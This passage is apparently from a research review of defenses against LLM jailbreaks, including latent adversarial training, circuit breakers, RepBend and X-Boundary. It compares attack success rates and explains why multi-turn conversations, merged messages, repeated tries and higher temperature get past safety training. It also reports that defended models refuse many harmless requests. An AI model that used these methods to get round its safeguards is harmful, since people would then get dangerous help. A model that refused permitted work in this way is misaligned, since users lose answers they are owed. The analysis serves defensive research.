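None of these re-tests covered latent adversarial training, but *MixAT* (2025) tested it while presenting a rival method. MixAT is a form of adversarial training that rewords a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. Its developers suspected that training on perturbations alone leaves a model open to attacks made of real text, because most perturbed states don't correspond to any text.

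They tested the published Llama-3 model with LAT, a second copy that they trained themselves with the public code, and their own model. The attacks included PAP, which rewrites a request using techniques of human persuasion, and a collection of jailbreaks that people had written by hand. The success rates are in percent, and the last row gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered:

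| | Undefended | LAT, published | LAT, retrained | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAP | 45.0 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 47.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 47.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 82.5 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| At least one of these | 90.0 | 40.0 | 67.5 | 25.0 |
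| Harmless requests answered | 98.0 | 63.6 | 84.4 | 40.0 |

For the published LAT model, the combined rate of 40 percent is four times the 10 percent that Li and colleagues got from six automated attacks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. *MixAT* used only the first 40 non-copyright behaviors in HarmBench's test set, so each request changes the rate by 2.5 points, and the confidence interval runs from about 25 to 55 percent. PAIR also succeeded more often than in Li and colleagues' test, at 20.0 percent against 5.8, which may be because the settings or requests differed.

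The published model resisted GCG and AutoDAN completely and failed most often against handwritten jailbreaks, persuasion and PAIR, which all use readable language. A developer who had run these attacks in 2024 would have learned that LAT was weaker against readable text than against strings of odd tokens, but not that people could break it on three quarters of the requests.

The retrained copy did much worse than the published one, with a combined rate of 67.5 percent. The MixAT team says it couldn't reproduce the published model's robustness from the public code. Because the team was promoting a rival method, its retrained copy is weaker evidence than the downloaded model. But Sheshadri and colleagues themselves found LAT sensitive to its settings, so another developer might well have the same trouble.

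### The harmless questions that robust models refuse

The last row of the table shows another drawback of these defenses. The published LAT model answered 63.6 percent of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, compared with 98.0 percent for the undefended Llama-3. The number of unanswered requests rose from 5 to 91.

Confirm Labs had found a similar problem with circuit breakers. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that the method raised the model's refusal rate from 4 to 38.5 percent on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Zou and colleagues had reported a smaller rise on WildChat, from 2.2 to 6.2 percent.

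Both measurements seem to be correct. When a Confirm Labs investigator repeated the WildChat test on 200 conversations, Llama-3 refused 5.5 percent and the rerouted model 9 percent, compared with 20 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The rerouted model's refusal rate on everyday requests is therefore moderate compared with a commercial model's, as its developers had argued. On OR-Bench, however, it refused far more often than the other models the investigator tried, which supports the suspicion that its mistaken refusals are mainly of questions that sound dangerous.

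The investigator suspected that rerouting had made the model react to certain words instead of to what was being asked. The model refused to help someone with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law", and to respond to a remark about a neighbor who dealt drugs. Scale's red-teamers made a similar complaint a few weeks later. Another participant in the discussion thought this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model also recognized a murder request phrased euphemistically and harmful requests translated into French. A third saw nothing wrong with refusing oddly suspicious requests.

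Refusals of harmless requests matter to a robustness claim because a developer can lower an attack success rate just by making a model refuse more requests of all kinds. The figures in the table fit this explanation, since the models that were harder to break also answered fewer harmless requests. But refusing more doesn't guarantee robustness. *MixAT* also tested a Llama-3 model trained only on embedding perturbations. It answered fewer than half of the harmless requests, and at least one attack still broke it on 82.5 percent of the harmful ones.

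### An attacker that has read the paper

The most damaging automated result for circuit breakers came in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user). They used gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red-teaming. Their success rates exceeded 90 percent for most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

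For each defense, they ran only the attacks they expected to work best, and for circuit breakers they chose reinforcement learning. In this attack, a language model without safety training writes a prompt, receives the defended model's answer and a score, and writes another prompt. Over many sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it writes prompts that score higher. The attack succeeded on 100 percent of the HarmBench requests they tried, and they checked the successes by hand.

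This attacker was adaptive in the strong sense because the researchers gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defense. It needed less access than the July 2024 attacks, since it used no gradients and changed nothing inside the model, but more than a chat user has, because its score used the model's token probabilities.

Each attempt appears to have been a single fresh message. The circuit-breaker paper limits its claim to single-turn conversations, so the human results don't count against it, but a single-turn attack that always succeeds does. The lack of an undefended baseline doesn't matter here, because the success rate without rerouting couldn't have been above 100 percent. Rerouting therefore can't have lowered the final success rate, though it may have made the attacker work longer.

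Nasr and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They group circuit breakers with two defenses against prompt injection as examples of training against existing attacks. They say all three generate adversarial examples and train on them, and they compare the failure to that of image classifiers trained on a fixed set of perturbations. Zou and colleagues would surely object, since rerouting trains on no jailbreaks. If it fails, it can't be because the model memorized particular attacks. A better explanation may be that a new context can change how the model represents the harmful answer.

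Nasr and colleagues add that adversarial training has given image classifiers meaningful robustness only when it searches for new perturbations throughout training, and even then only against the attacks it searches over. LAT does search throughout training, but it perturbs the model's internal activations, which a human attacker can't change directly. Nasr and colleagues didn't test LAT, but the results in *MixAT* fit their warning, since the published LAT model was weaker against reworded requests than against GCG.

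### What the contest tested

The human part of the study was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants broke every challenge, but the contest didn't include circuit breakers. It covered five other defenses, and all the challenges were prompt injections against AI agents in a test environment called AgentDojo.

The contest compares people and programs more evenly than the 2024 test did. Contestants and an automated search attacked the same defended system in 29 scenarios. The search broke 69 percent of the scenarios within 800 queries, while at least one contestant broke each of them. That comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them were trying and the search had a single run. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search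 did.

By late 2025, a good automated attack could match a skilled individual on prompt injections, but not a large group of people. This may not be true of jailbreaks, though the 100 percent success rate against circuit breakers suggests that automated attacks had improved there too. None of these attacks was available ready-made in August 2024.

### How much effort a test should assume

Nasr and colleagues use these results to argue that a robustness claim means little unless the defense was tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has ample resources. They borrow this standard from computer security, where a system has to withstand an opponent who knows its design. Static tests are inadequate because real attackers will try things that no existing dataset contains, and tests with small budgets measure the attacker's limits instead of the defense's strength. Even a strong test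 proves nothing about attacks that nobody has thought of, so they write that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

They accept a defense that relies, as encryption does, on the amount of computation needed to break it, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't qualify.

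One objection is that most people who want to misuse a chatbot don't have a cluster or a team of specialists. The reader who criticized the single-request test in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* made a version of this argument in 2024. On this view, a defense should be judged by how much extra work it causes attackers. If an attacker needs four times as many GCG runs for each success, has to choose targets by hand, and still gets unreliable results, the reader would call that a very strong result for circuit breakers.

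If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for one success. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the defense MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one Gemini model from 11.1 to 0.4 percent, which raises the average from 9 submissions to 250. The contestants still broke it, so a test that recorded only whether anyone succeeded would show no benefit from MELON. Several other defenses in the contest did not lower the success rate against many of the models, and a pass-or-fail test would not distinguish them from MELON.

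The same reasoning helps reconcile the 100 percent success rate against circuit breakers with the low rates before it. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker 160 attempts at each request, in 32 sessions of five. If the attempts were independent, a 2.8 percent success rate on each would be enough to succeed on 99 percent of requests. The attacker learned as it went along, so 2.8 percent isn't an estimate of its actual success rate per attempt. But the calculation shows that an attacker who keeps trying can succeed on almost every request even if the model resists nearly every individual attempt.

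Success doesn't rise so evenly when some requests are harder than others. Over a whole test set, the expected rate after *N* independent tries is

ASR(*N*) = average over requests of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*]

where *pᵢ* is the chance of success on request *i* in one try. Suppose that half the requests have a 10 percent chance and the other half a 0.1 percent chance. The success rate is then 5 percent after one try, 55 percent after 100 and 82 percent after 1,000. All three describe the same model and the same attack.

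Extrapolating from a small attack budget to a large one is also risky. Researchers who sampled many variations of a prompt had reported that attack success follows a power law in the number of tries, which would let a developer estimate the effect of a thousand tries from a hundred. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law, and suggests that a reported change of pattern at large numbers of tries may come from the limited size of the datasets.

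Even a small sampling budget makes a difference. When the MixAT team sampled ten answers to each attack prompt on its own Llama-3 model, raising the temperature left the average success rate about the same but made it more likely that at least one of the ten answers would be harmful. A user needs no expertise to regenerate an answer ten times.

How much the extra computation counts in favor of circuit breakers depends on the attacker. For someone with the right hardware, running GCG four times instead of once adds only an hour per request, assuming the 20 minutes per run that Mazeika and colleagues needed for a model of similar size. That may deter someone who needs hundreds of answers, because GCG has to search again for each request. But once someone has written a jailbreak by hand that works on many requests, others can reuse it with no further effort.

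Breaking these models did not take unlimited resources either. In the 2024 test, a successful jailbreak of the rerouted Llama-3 through a chat window took a red-teamer less than 15 minutes on average. The objection about unlimited resources is a good reason to report how much time and computation an attack takes, and a fair answer to anyone who thinks a single jailbreak makes a defense worthless. It is less convincing as a defense of circuit breakers, because the least resource-intensive attack anyone had measured used no gradients, token probabilities or GPUs.

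## Why conversations of several turns succeed

Scale AI's red-teamers broke the rerouted Llama-3 on 51.7 percent of HarmBench's requests, while six automated attacks together broke it on 8.3 percent. The red-teamers had several turns, human skill and repeated tries, and the remedy depends on which of these explains the gap. If the turns explain it, developers need to train and test on conversations. If skill explains it, better attacking programs should close the gap even with single messages. If the extra tries explain it, the automated attacks may have looked weak only because they stopped early.

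The human test can't separate these causes, but later experiments take at least one of the advantages away.

### A program in place of the red-teamers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also tested attacks over several turns, but used a program instead of people. They attacked the published rerouted Llama-3 and the undefended original with Crescendo, whose code had come out too late for the human test. In Crescendo, each message looks harmless by itself and builds on what the model has already written. One language model wrote the messages, and another judged the replies against written criteria. A run could last up to ten turns, and the attacking model could backtrack up to ten times.

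The team chose ten harmful objectives, including phishing, credit-card fraud and propaganda that incites violence, and ran the attack 20 times for each. The models refused all ten when asked directly. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2 percent of runs against the rerouted model and 64.2 percent against the undefended one. Rerouting therefore cut the success rate by about 16 percent, compared with 90 percent in its developers' tests on Llama-3.

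Even that small benefit is uncertain. Most of the success rates for individual objectives aren't multiples of 5 percent, as they would be if all 20 runs had counted, so some runs seem to be missing. One set of counts that reproduces all the published rates has 83 successes in 153 runs for the rerouted model and 111 in 173 for the undefended one. On those counts, the 95 percent margin for the difference is

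1.96 √(0.542 × 0.458/153 + 0.642 × 0.358/173) ≈ 0.106

which is slightly more than the difference itself. A large part of the difference also comes from a single objective, a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, on which rerouting cut the success rate from 55.6 to 7.1 percent. For a blog post promoting self-harm, the rate fell from 68.8 to 38.5 percent. The other eight rates changed by 16 points or less, and the one for converting a firearm went up. Without the Molotov objective, the overall rates would be about 59 and 65 percent.

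Bullwinkel and colleagues' 54.2 percent is the share of runs that succeeded, while Li and colleagues' 51.7 percent is the share of requests that human red-teamers broke, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Counted by request, Crescendo broke all ten, with at least one successful run for each against the rerouted model. However, the researchers picked those ten requests, which are a much smaller and less varied sample than HarmBench's 240.

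The judging was also weaker. The team found that the judging models didn't always agree with the team's own definition of success, so it carried out five attacks by hand for closer study. The exact rate of 54.2 percent therefore deserves little weight. Still, if the true rate were 10 percent and the judge caught every real success, it would have to mislabel 49 percent of the failures as successes to produce that figure. It seems safe to conclude that a program can often break this model over several turns, without a skilled person writing the messages.

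### The same answer after different conversations

Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly wanted to know why conversations of several turns succeed. Representation rerouting depends on the premise that a model represents a harmful answer in about the same way whatever comes before it. The team tested this by keeping a finished harmful answer fixed and changing only the text before it, so any change in the representations of the answer's tokens must come from the context.

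To interpret the representations, the team trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They took 2,400 pairs of a request and an answer from each of Zou and colleagues' two sets, one harmful and one harmless. All were single exchanges. Each answer token gave a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the team labeled harmful or harmless according to its set. The vectors came from layer 20 of the rerouted model, one of the two layers where the rerouting loss applies, and from the last layer of the undefended model. On the 20 percent of the data held back for testing, the probes were right 99.9 percent of the time for the rerouted model and 99.7 percent for the undefended one.

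The team then applied the probes to the five conversations that it had conducted by hand, all of which had broken the rerouted model. If a conversation has *n* exchanges, each with a prompt *p* and a reply *r*, then the last *k* of them form the input

*x*_k = *p*_{n−k+1} ∘ *r*_{n−k+1} ∘ … ∘ *p*_n ∘ *r*_n

The model reads only the last prompt and the harmful answer at *k* = 1, and the whole conversation at *k* = *n*. In every case the team measured the share of tokens in the final answer, *r*_n, that the probe classified as harmful.

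The share classified as harmful tended to fall in both models as the team added earlier exchanges. The first added exchange usually caused a sharp drop, though not in the firearm conversation, perhaps because the harmful training set doesn't cover firearms well. With the full conversation included, the answers were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. When the team replaced the conversation with the plain harmful request and left the answer unchanged, the share consistently rose by a large amount.

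The team also projected the vectors onto two dimensions. In the rerouted model, the harmful and harmless training examples formed clearly separate clusters, as expected after training that pushes them apart. The answers that followed a full conversation mostly overlapped with the harmless cluster. The projection was less informative for the undefended model, since it captured only 6.7 percent of the variation and the clusters barely separated.

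The retain loss protects answers in the harmless cluster from rerouting. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model stays in the state it has for harmless conversation because no single prompt has an openly harmful context. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as benign. The undefended model shows the same trend, so the shift isn't merely a side effect of rerouting.

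The premise is therefore wrong as a general claim. Even the approximate version fails for these five conversations, though it may still hold for many other inputs. For instance, prefilling changes the opening of the answer but leaves the harmful request visible, and rerouting worked well against it in the developers' tests.

### One long message

Rerouting seems to fail for some reason other than the number of turns in the attack. In a further test, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the entire history, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message and removed the markers showing which parts the model had written. The share of harmful-looking tokens was nearly identical, and the model generally still produced the harmful answer.

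The model's response depends on the content of its context, and it makes little difference whether that content arrives in one message or five. One long message can carry the same context as a conversation of several turns, so the circuit-breaker paper's restriction to single-turn conversations doesn't quite mark the limit of what rerouting can handle.

The team also hid the model's earlier replies from the final answer while leaving the user's messages visible. In some conversations the share of harmful-looking tokens then rose, which suggests that the model's replies had helped make the answer look harmless. In others the share hardly changed, so the user's messages probably had most of the effect.

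Attackers still benefit from using several turns, because the one-message version requires someone to write the replies that the model would otherwise supply. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this makes the one-message version impractical as a jailbreak. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by leaving the replies out. It merged the user's messages from each conversation that Scale had published into one message. On models without circuit breakers, the merged messages succeeded 70.6 to 95.9 percent of the time, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. The comparison favors the merged messages, because each conversation was merged in three formats and only the best score counted, while the original had one try. For example, three independent tries with a 50 percent chance each would succeed at least once 87.5 percent of the time.

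Even with that correction, separate turns don't seem essential to delivering these attacks, though they may have been essential to finding them. The red-teamers wrote each message after reading the model's last reply, so the merged messages still reflect what they learned from those replies.

### Limits of the five conversations

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared identical tokens, which gives strong evidence that context changes the representation of an answer, but their evidence about what the change means is weaker. The team trained the probes only on single exchanges, so the probes' 99.9 percent accuracy doesn't show how well they work on an answer that follows a long conversation. The team acknowledges that it can't tell how much the probes measure harmfulness rather than some other difference between the training examples and the conversations. The test data may also have been easy,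 because the team describes a random split of the token vectors, which could put tokens from the same answer in both the training and the test set.

The team compared the full conversation, the same history in one message, the history with the replies hidden, and the plain harmful request. They did not test an ordinary conversation about an unrelated subject, which would have been a useful control. If putting one before a harmful answer also lowered the share of harmful-looking tokens, some of the effect would come from having any earlier conversation at all.

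All five conversations were also successful attacks. Without failed ones to compare, the study can't show that the shift distinguishes jailbreaks that work from those that don't. The connection is very plausible for the rerouted model, at least, because if an answer's vectors lie among the harmless ones, the rerouting has not affected it. A stronger test would change the representations directly and check whether the model then stopped answering.

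The study covers one attack and one base model, with and without one defense. It did not measure the internals of a model trained with LAT, which human attackers broke more often than the rerouted model. LAT searches for perturbations close to the representation of a plain harmful request, so a long, innocent-looking conversation might well take the model outside the region it was trained on, but this is a guess by analogy.

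### What repeated tries are worth

An attacker with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent try has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the Molotov objective, the rerouted model looks robust at 7.1 percent per run, but ten independent runs would break it at least once 52 percent of the time.

This could also explain the human result. A conversation of ten messages gives an attacker ten chances to get a harmful answer, so it may gain little over ten separate messages. Rough numbers make this look plausible. Against the rerouted Llama-3, the undisguised request succeeded 1.2 percent of the time in the developers' tests, and PAIR succeeded 5.4 percent of the time in Li and colleagues' tests. If every request were equally hard, about 60 independent tries at the first rate, or 13 at the second, would match the red-teamers' 51.7 percent,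 and a person can send that many messages in half an hour.

Repeating a harmful request does work against models without these defenses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 7B 50 undisguised harmful requests at a common default temperature. With one answer per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100 percent according to a search for refusal phrases, 80 percent according to a trained classifier, and 50 percent according to a language model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the share at about 42 percent. The 100 percent figure means very little, because the search also counted gibberish without a refusal phrase as a success, but even 42 percent is a large rise from zero.

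The weak point of the argument is the assumption that all requests are equally hard. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, replayed Scale's recorded conversations on Llama-3.1-8B up to ten times each, which makes it possible to check the formula. The judge was Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, and the figures are percentages:

| Tries | Measured success rate | Formula, if all were equally hard |
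|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 96.5 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 99.9 |

Trying again raises the success rate by 29 points, even though the user's messages never change. But most of the gain comes within the first five tries, and nearly a quarter of the conversations fail all ten times. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they allowed one attack five answers per request instead of one. Its success rate on the model Vicuna rose from 32 to 66 percent, less than the 85 percent the formula predicts.

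Some requests also seem harder than others to get past the rerouted Llama-3. If the six automated attacks in the human study had succeeded independently, together they would have broken about 12 percent of the requests. They broke 8.3 percent, because they often succeeded on the same ones. The estimates of 13 and 60 tries are therefore too low, possibly much too low, and some requests might never succeed without a different approach.

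Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. Song and colleagues had people check a sample of answers from their own conversations and found that Llama Guard had wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of Llama-3.1's harmless answers. If such errors were independent, ten tries would produce at least one false success in 22 percent of the conversations that never led to a harmful answer. Some of the rise from 48.8 to 77.5 percent may therefore come from these errors.

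The effect of temperature also depends on repetition, which may be why one of Scale's red-teamers noticed no big difference between the settings. In an experiment on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found, as the *MixAT* team had, that higher temperatures helped repeated tries much more than single ones. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had had almost none. Someone judging the setting by a typical reply wouldn't notice this.

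### Search budgets and the next message

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes automated conversations succeed. It divides each attack into five parts that can be changed one at a time: the general strategy, the generator that writes the next message, the method for revising a failed message, the judge, and the control policy that decides whether to continue, retry or start over.

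They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 of HarmBench's standard behaviors. Each attack first had the budget that its developers had intended, with at most 50 messages. It then had at most ten messages, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues scored the results with each attack's own judge, and again by counting only the successes on which three judges agreed. These are the success rates for the undefended Llama-3-8B, in percent:

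| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 61.0 | 57.9 | 52.8 | 45.9 |
| X-Teaming | 76.6 | 45.3 | 59.5 | 39.0 |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7 | 62.9 | 41.5 | 34.6 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 93.1 | 88.7 | 25.2 | 22.6 |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 18.9 |

With the smaller budget, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker lost between 21 and 31 points on this model, and between 12 and 36 points across the four models tested. Much of their success came from being able to search for longer. Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door lost at most 7.5 points on any model, and Crescendo did slightly better on some models with the smaller budget. This counts against the idea that a conversation is only a series of separate chances, although ten messages with retries still allow several such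 chances.

The judge mattered at least as much. Requiring three judges to agree lowered the success rate of Foot-in-the-Door, which had appeared to be the strongest attack on Llama-3-8B, from 93.1 to 25.2 percent. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 61.0 to 52.8 percent. If stricter judging lowered the 54 percent rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured against the rerouted model in the same proportion as Crescendo's, it would be about 47 percent.

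Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and replaced its parts one at a time with those of the other attacks, keeping the budget and judge fixed. Changing the generator made the largest difference, while changing the methods for revising messages and controlling the conversation had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the strict conditions, both write each message after seeing the latest reply, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance.

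Experienced red-teamers use the last reply to write a good next message, and this is probably the closest these experiments come to measuring skill. It seems to matter more than the rules for when to retry. A program can also do it, which fits the results against the rerouted model. However, the five attacks differ in many other ways, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of reading the replies, though it is a likely explanation.

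A separate experiment compared a version of the attack that used a different planned strategy on each run with one that repeated a single strategy with some randomness in the wording. The repeated strategy reached a high success rate within a few runs, and the varied version caught up more slowly. An attacker may therefore not need many different strategies if they can try a good one several times.

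Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, so their results don't show how much using several turns raises the success rate. Single-turn results from other studies differ too much to provide a baseline. Against the same undefended Llama-3, PAIR succeeded 18.7 percent of the time in Zou and colleagues' tests and 67.5 percent in *MixAT*'s. Every figure in the last column of the table lies between those two.

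### Single messages and conversations in one study

Song and colleagues compared single messages with conversations directly. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. They used another program to write single-message jailbreaks for the same aims, then measured how often each kind succeeded on the first try. Conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points.

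Song and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that makes this result hard to interpret. Language models wrote the new conversations, and the team kept only those that succeeded in at least three quarters of the combinations of test model and judge. They describe no such selection for the single messages. Removing the failures from only one side of a comparison makes that side do better, whether or not the number of turns matters. The two kinds of attack also came from different programs, and one program may have been better than the other.

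A smaller test in the same study avoids the selection. The team took 50 new harmful requests and had its programs turn them into conversations, without discarding the ones that failed. The first-try success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Original request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

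The gains are much smaller here, between 3 and 13 points, and on Llama-3.1 the longer conversations did worse than the shorter ones. With only 50 requests, 8 percent is four successes, so chance could explain much of these differences. By the retry formula, three independent tries, each with an 8 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 22 percent of the time if all requests were equally hard. That is slightly better than the best conversation result on Llama-3.1. Requests aren't equally hard, so matching the conversations would probably take more than three tries, but perhaps not many more.

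This is the best evidence here that conversations gain little over repeated messages, but it applies to scripted conversations. The programs wrote all the messages before the target model had replied, so they couldn't react to a refusal or build on a useful answer. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, the two attacks that did react were the strongest under strict conditions. Extra turns could still add a lot when the attacker can respond to the model, even if they add little to a script.

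### How much each cause contributes

None of the three advantages seems indispensable. Crescendo broke the rerouted model without a person writing the messages, and the same history worked when sent as one message. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues always succeeded, without people or conversations, though it needed many attempts and access to token probabilities. A conversation seems to achieve something similar with far fewer messages and only a chat window. The internal measurements suggest this is because a conversation gives the attacker an easy way to build up a context in which the model represents a harmful answer as harmless.

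We don't yet know how much each advantage contributed to the 43-point gap between people and programs, because every comparison changes several things at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the people with a program, but they also changed the requests and the judge and let the program retry. Ha and colleagues merged the turns into single messages, but they gave those messages three tries and started from conversations in which skilled people had already succeeded. Song and colleagues varied the number of turns, but they did not use the same program to write the single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

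Researchers could separate the causes by building on the experiments that Li and colleagues proposed, giving people and programs the same requests, judge and number of messages. The most informative group would be skilled people who can send as many messages as they like but must start a new chat for each one. The conversation itself would explain little of the human result if these people still broke the rerouted model on about half of the requests, and most of it if their success rate fell to around PAIR's 5 percent.

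## Later defenses that act on internal representations

Representation rerouting fails when a conversation leads the model to represent a harmful answer as a harmless one. Some later defenses keep rerouting but change its loss or training data. Others check the text of the conversation or the model's activations for signs of harm.

### A loss with no stopping point

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the angle in the rerouting loss with a distance. Their method, RepBend, also trains adapters alongside a frozen copy of the model. If **v** = **h′** − **h** is the difference between the adapted and the original representation of a text, the loss is

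L = ½‖**v**_safe‖ − α‖**v**_unsafe‖ − β · cos(A) + γ · KL

The first term keeps the representations of safe text close to the original ones, much like RR's retain loss. The second pushes the representations of harmful text away from their originals. The third increases cos(A), the average similarity among a set A of representations of harmful requests, some followed by harmful answers and some by safe ones. This draws them toward a single direction, which the researchers intend to be a refusal. KL measures how much the model's token probabilities have changed on safe text.

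In the earlier two-dimensional example, the rerouting loss reaches zero once training has turned (1, 0) into (0, 1). RepBend's second term can keep falling because it decreases as the vector moves farther from the original. That distance is 1.41 at (0, 1), 2 at (−1, 0) and 5.10 at (0, 5), so training can lower the loss by reversing the vector or making it longer. Only the other terms limit this, which may be why the researchers found the method sometimes sensitive to the weights they chose for the loss terms.

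They ran eight tests: undisguised HarmBench requests, three collections of ready-made jailbreak prompts, the persuasion attack PAP, GCG, prefilling and the embedding attack. They compared RepBend with the published rerouted Llama-3 and with a rerouted model that they trained themselves. These are the results for Llama-3, in percent:

| | Undefended | RR, published | RR, retrained | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
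| Average success, five black-box tests | – | 6.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Average success, three white-box tests | – | 10.2 | 18.0 | 3.3 |
| Average success, all eight | 34.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 85.1 | 85.8 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 92.0 | 52.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |

RepBend has the lowest overall average attack success rate, but most of its advantage over the retrained RR model comes from the embedding attack, which succeeded 41.7 percent of the time against that model and 3.3 percent against RepBend. Over the other seven tests, the average is 3.8 percent for the retrained RR model and 3.1 percent for RepBend. Schwinn and Geisler's re-test of the published rerouted Llama-3 showed that the embedding attack's success depends heavily on its search, so an attack with a better search might succeed much more often against RepBend too.

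The paper reports that undisguised requests succeeded 13.44 percent of the time against the published model, compared with 1.2 percent in Zou and colleagues' test. The paper also gives 13.44 percent for the published Mistral model, so one of those two 13.44 figures may be a copying error.

The published RR model answered only about half of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which are worded like harmful ones. Its good score on XSTest means little because its developers had trained it on that benchmark. RepBend answered far more of the WildJailbreak requests, but so did the retrained RR model. Yousefpour and colleagues drew part of their training data from WildJailbreak, so the new data probably explains more of this improvement than the new loss does.

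All eight tests in the main results deliver the attack in a single message, and nobody attacked the model live, so the paper doesn't show whether RepBend would resist people in conversation better than RR. Like a rerouted model, the RepBend model produced random tokens when the researchers forced it to begin with a compliant opening. They could also restore its harmful behavior by fine-tuning it on unsafe data.

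### Harmful answers taken from conversations

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to defend against multi-turn attacks. It keeps RR's two losses, adds new harmful training data to improve robustness, and adds a third loss to reduce mistaken refusals.

The new data came from ActorAttack, a program that writes innocent-looking conversations about people and things connected with a harmful subject. The researchers used these conversations to attack another model, DeepSeek's chat model, and kept the answers that HarmBench's judge classified as harmful. According to an appendix, they added these answers to the rerouting data with "their corresponding single-turn queries". If so, the new rerouting examples paired plain requests with answers that conversations had elicited, and left out the conversations themselves.

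The third loss concerns what they call boundary-safe requests, meaning harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as what meth does to the body. They sampled up to 500 such prompts and had GPT-4o answer them. Let **r** be the trained model's representation of a refusal and **b** the original model's representation of one of these harmless exchanges. The separation loss is

L_sep = ReLU(cos(**r**, **b**))

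This loss has the same form as the rerouting loss. Lu and colleagues use refusals as a stand-in for harmful text because they expect the other two losses to move most harmful representations toward refusals. That expectation is questionable, since RR's loss does not push representations toward refusals more than in any other direction, and rerouted models often produce gibberish. The loss still reduces refusals of harmless questions, which is its purpose.

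The ablation on Llama-3 shows what each change did. The first three rows give attack success rates and the last four give the share of harmless requests that the model refused, all in percent:

| | Undefended | RR, original data | RR with new harmful data | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 58.5 | 36.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| RedQueen | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Crescendo | 34.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
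| XSTest | 6.8 | 12.0 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| OKTest | 9.0 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 14.0 |
| OR-Bench | 8.0 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| PHTest | 13.7 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 28.7 |

The new harmful data more than halved ActorAttack's success rate but doubled refusals on PHTest. X-Boundary kept the robustness and removed most of the added refusals, partly by training on harmless sensitive questions. The team drew those questions from the same source as OR-Bench, so that benchmark overstates the improvement, even though the team filtered out the test items. XSTest and OKTest are fairer tests, and refusals fell a lot on them as well.

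Adding harmless questions without the separation loss can weaken the defense. On Mistral, this raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5 to 30.0 percent, and adding the separation loss lowered it to 13.5 percent.

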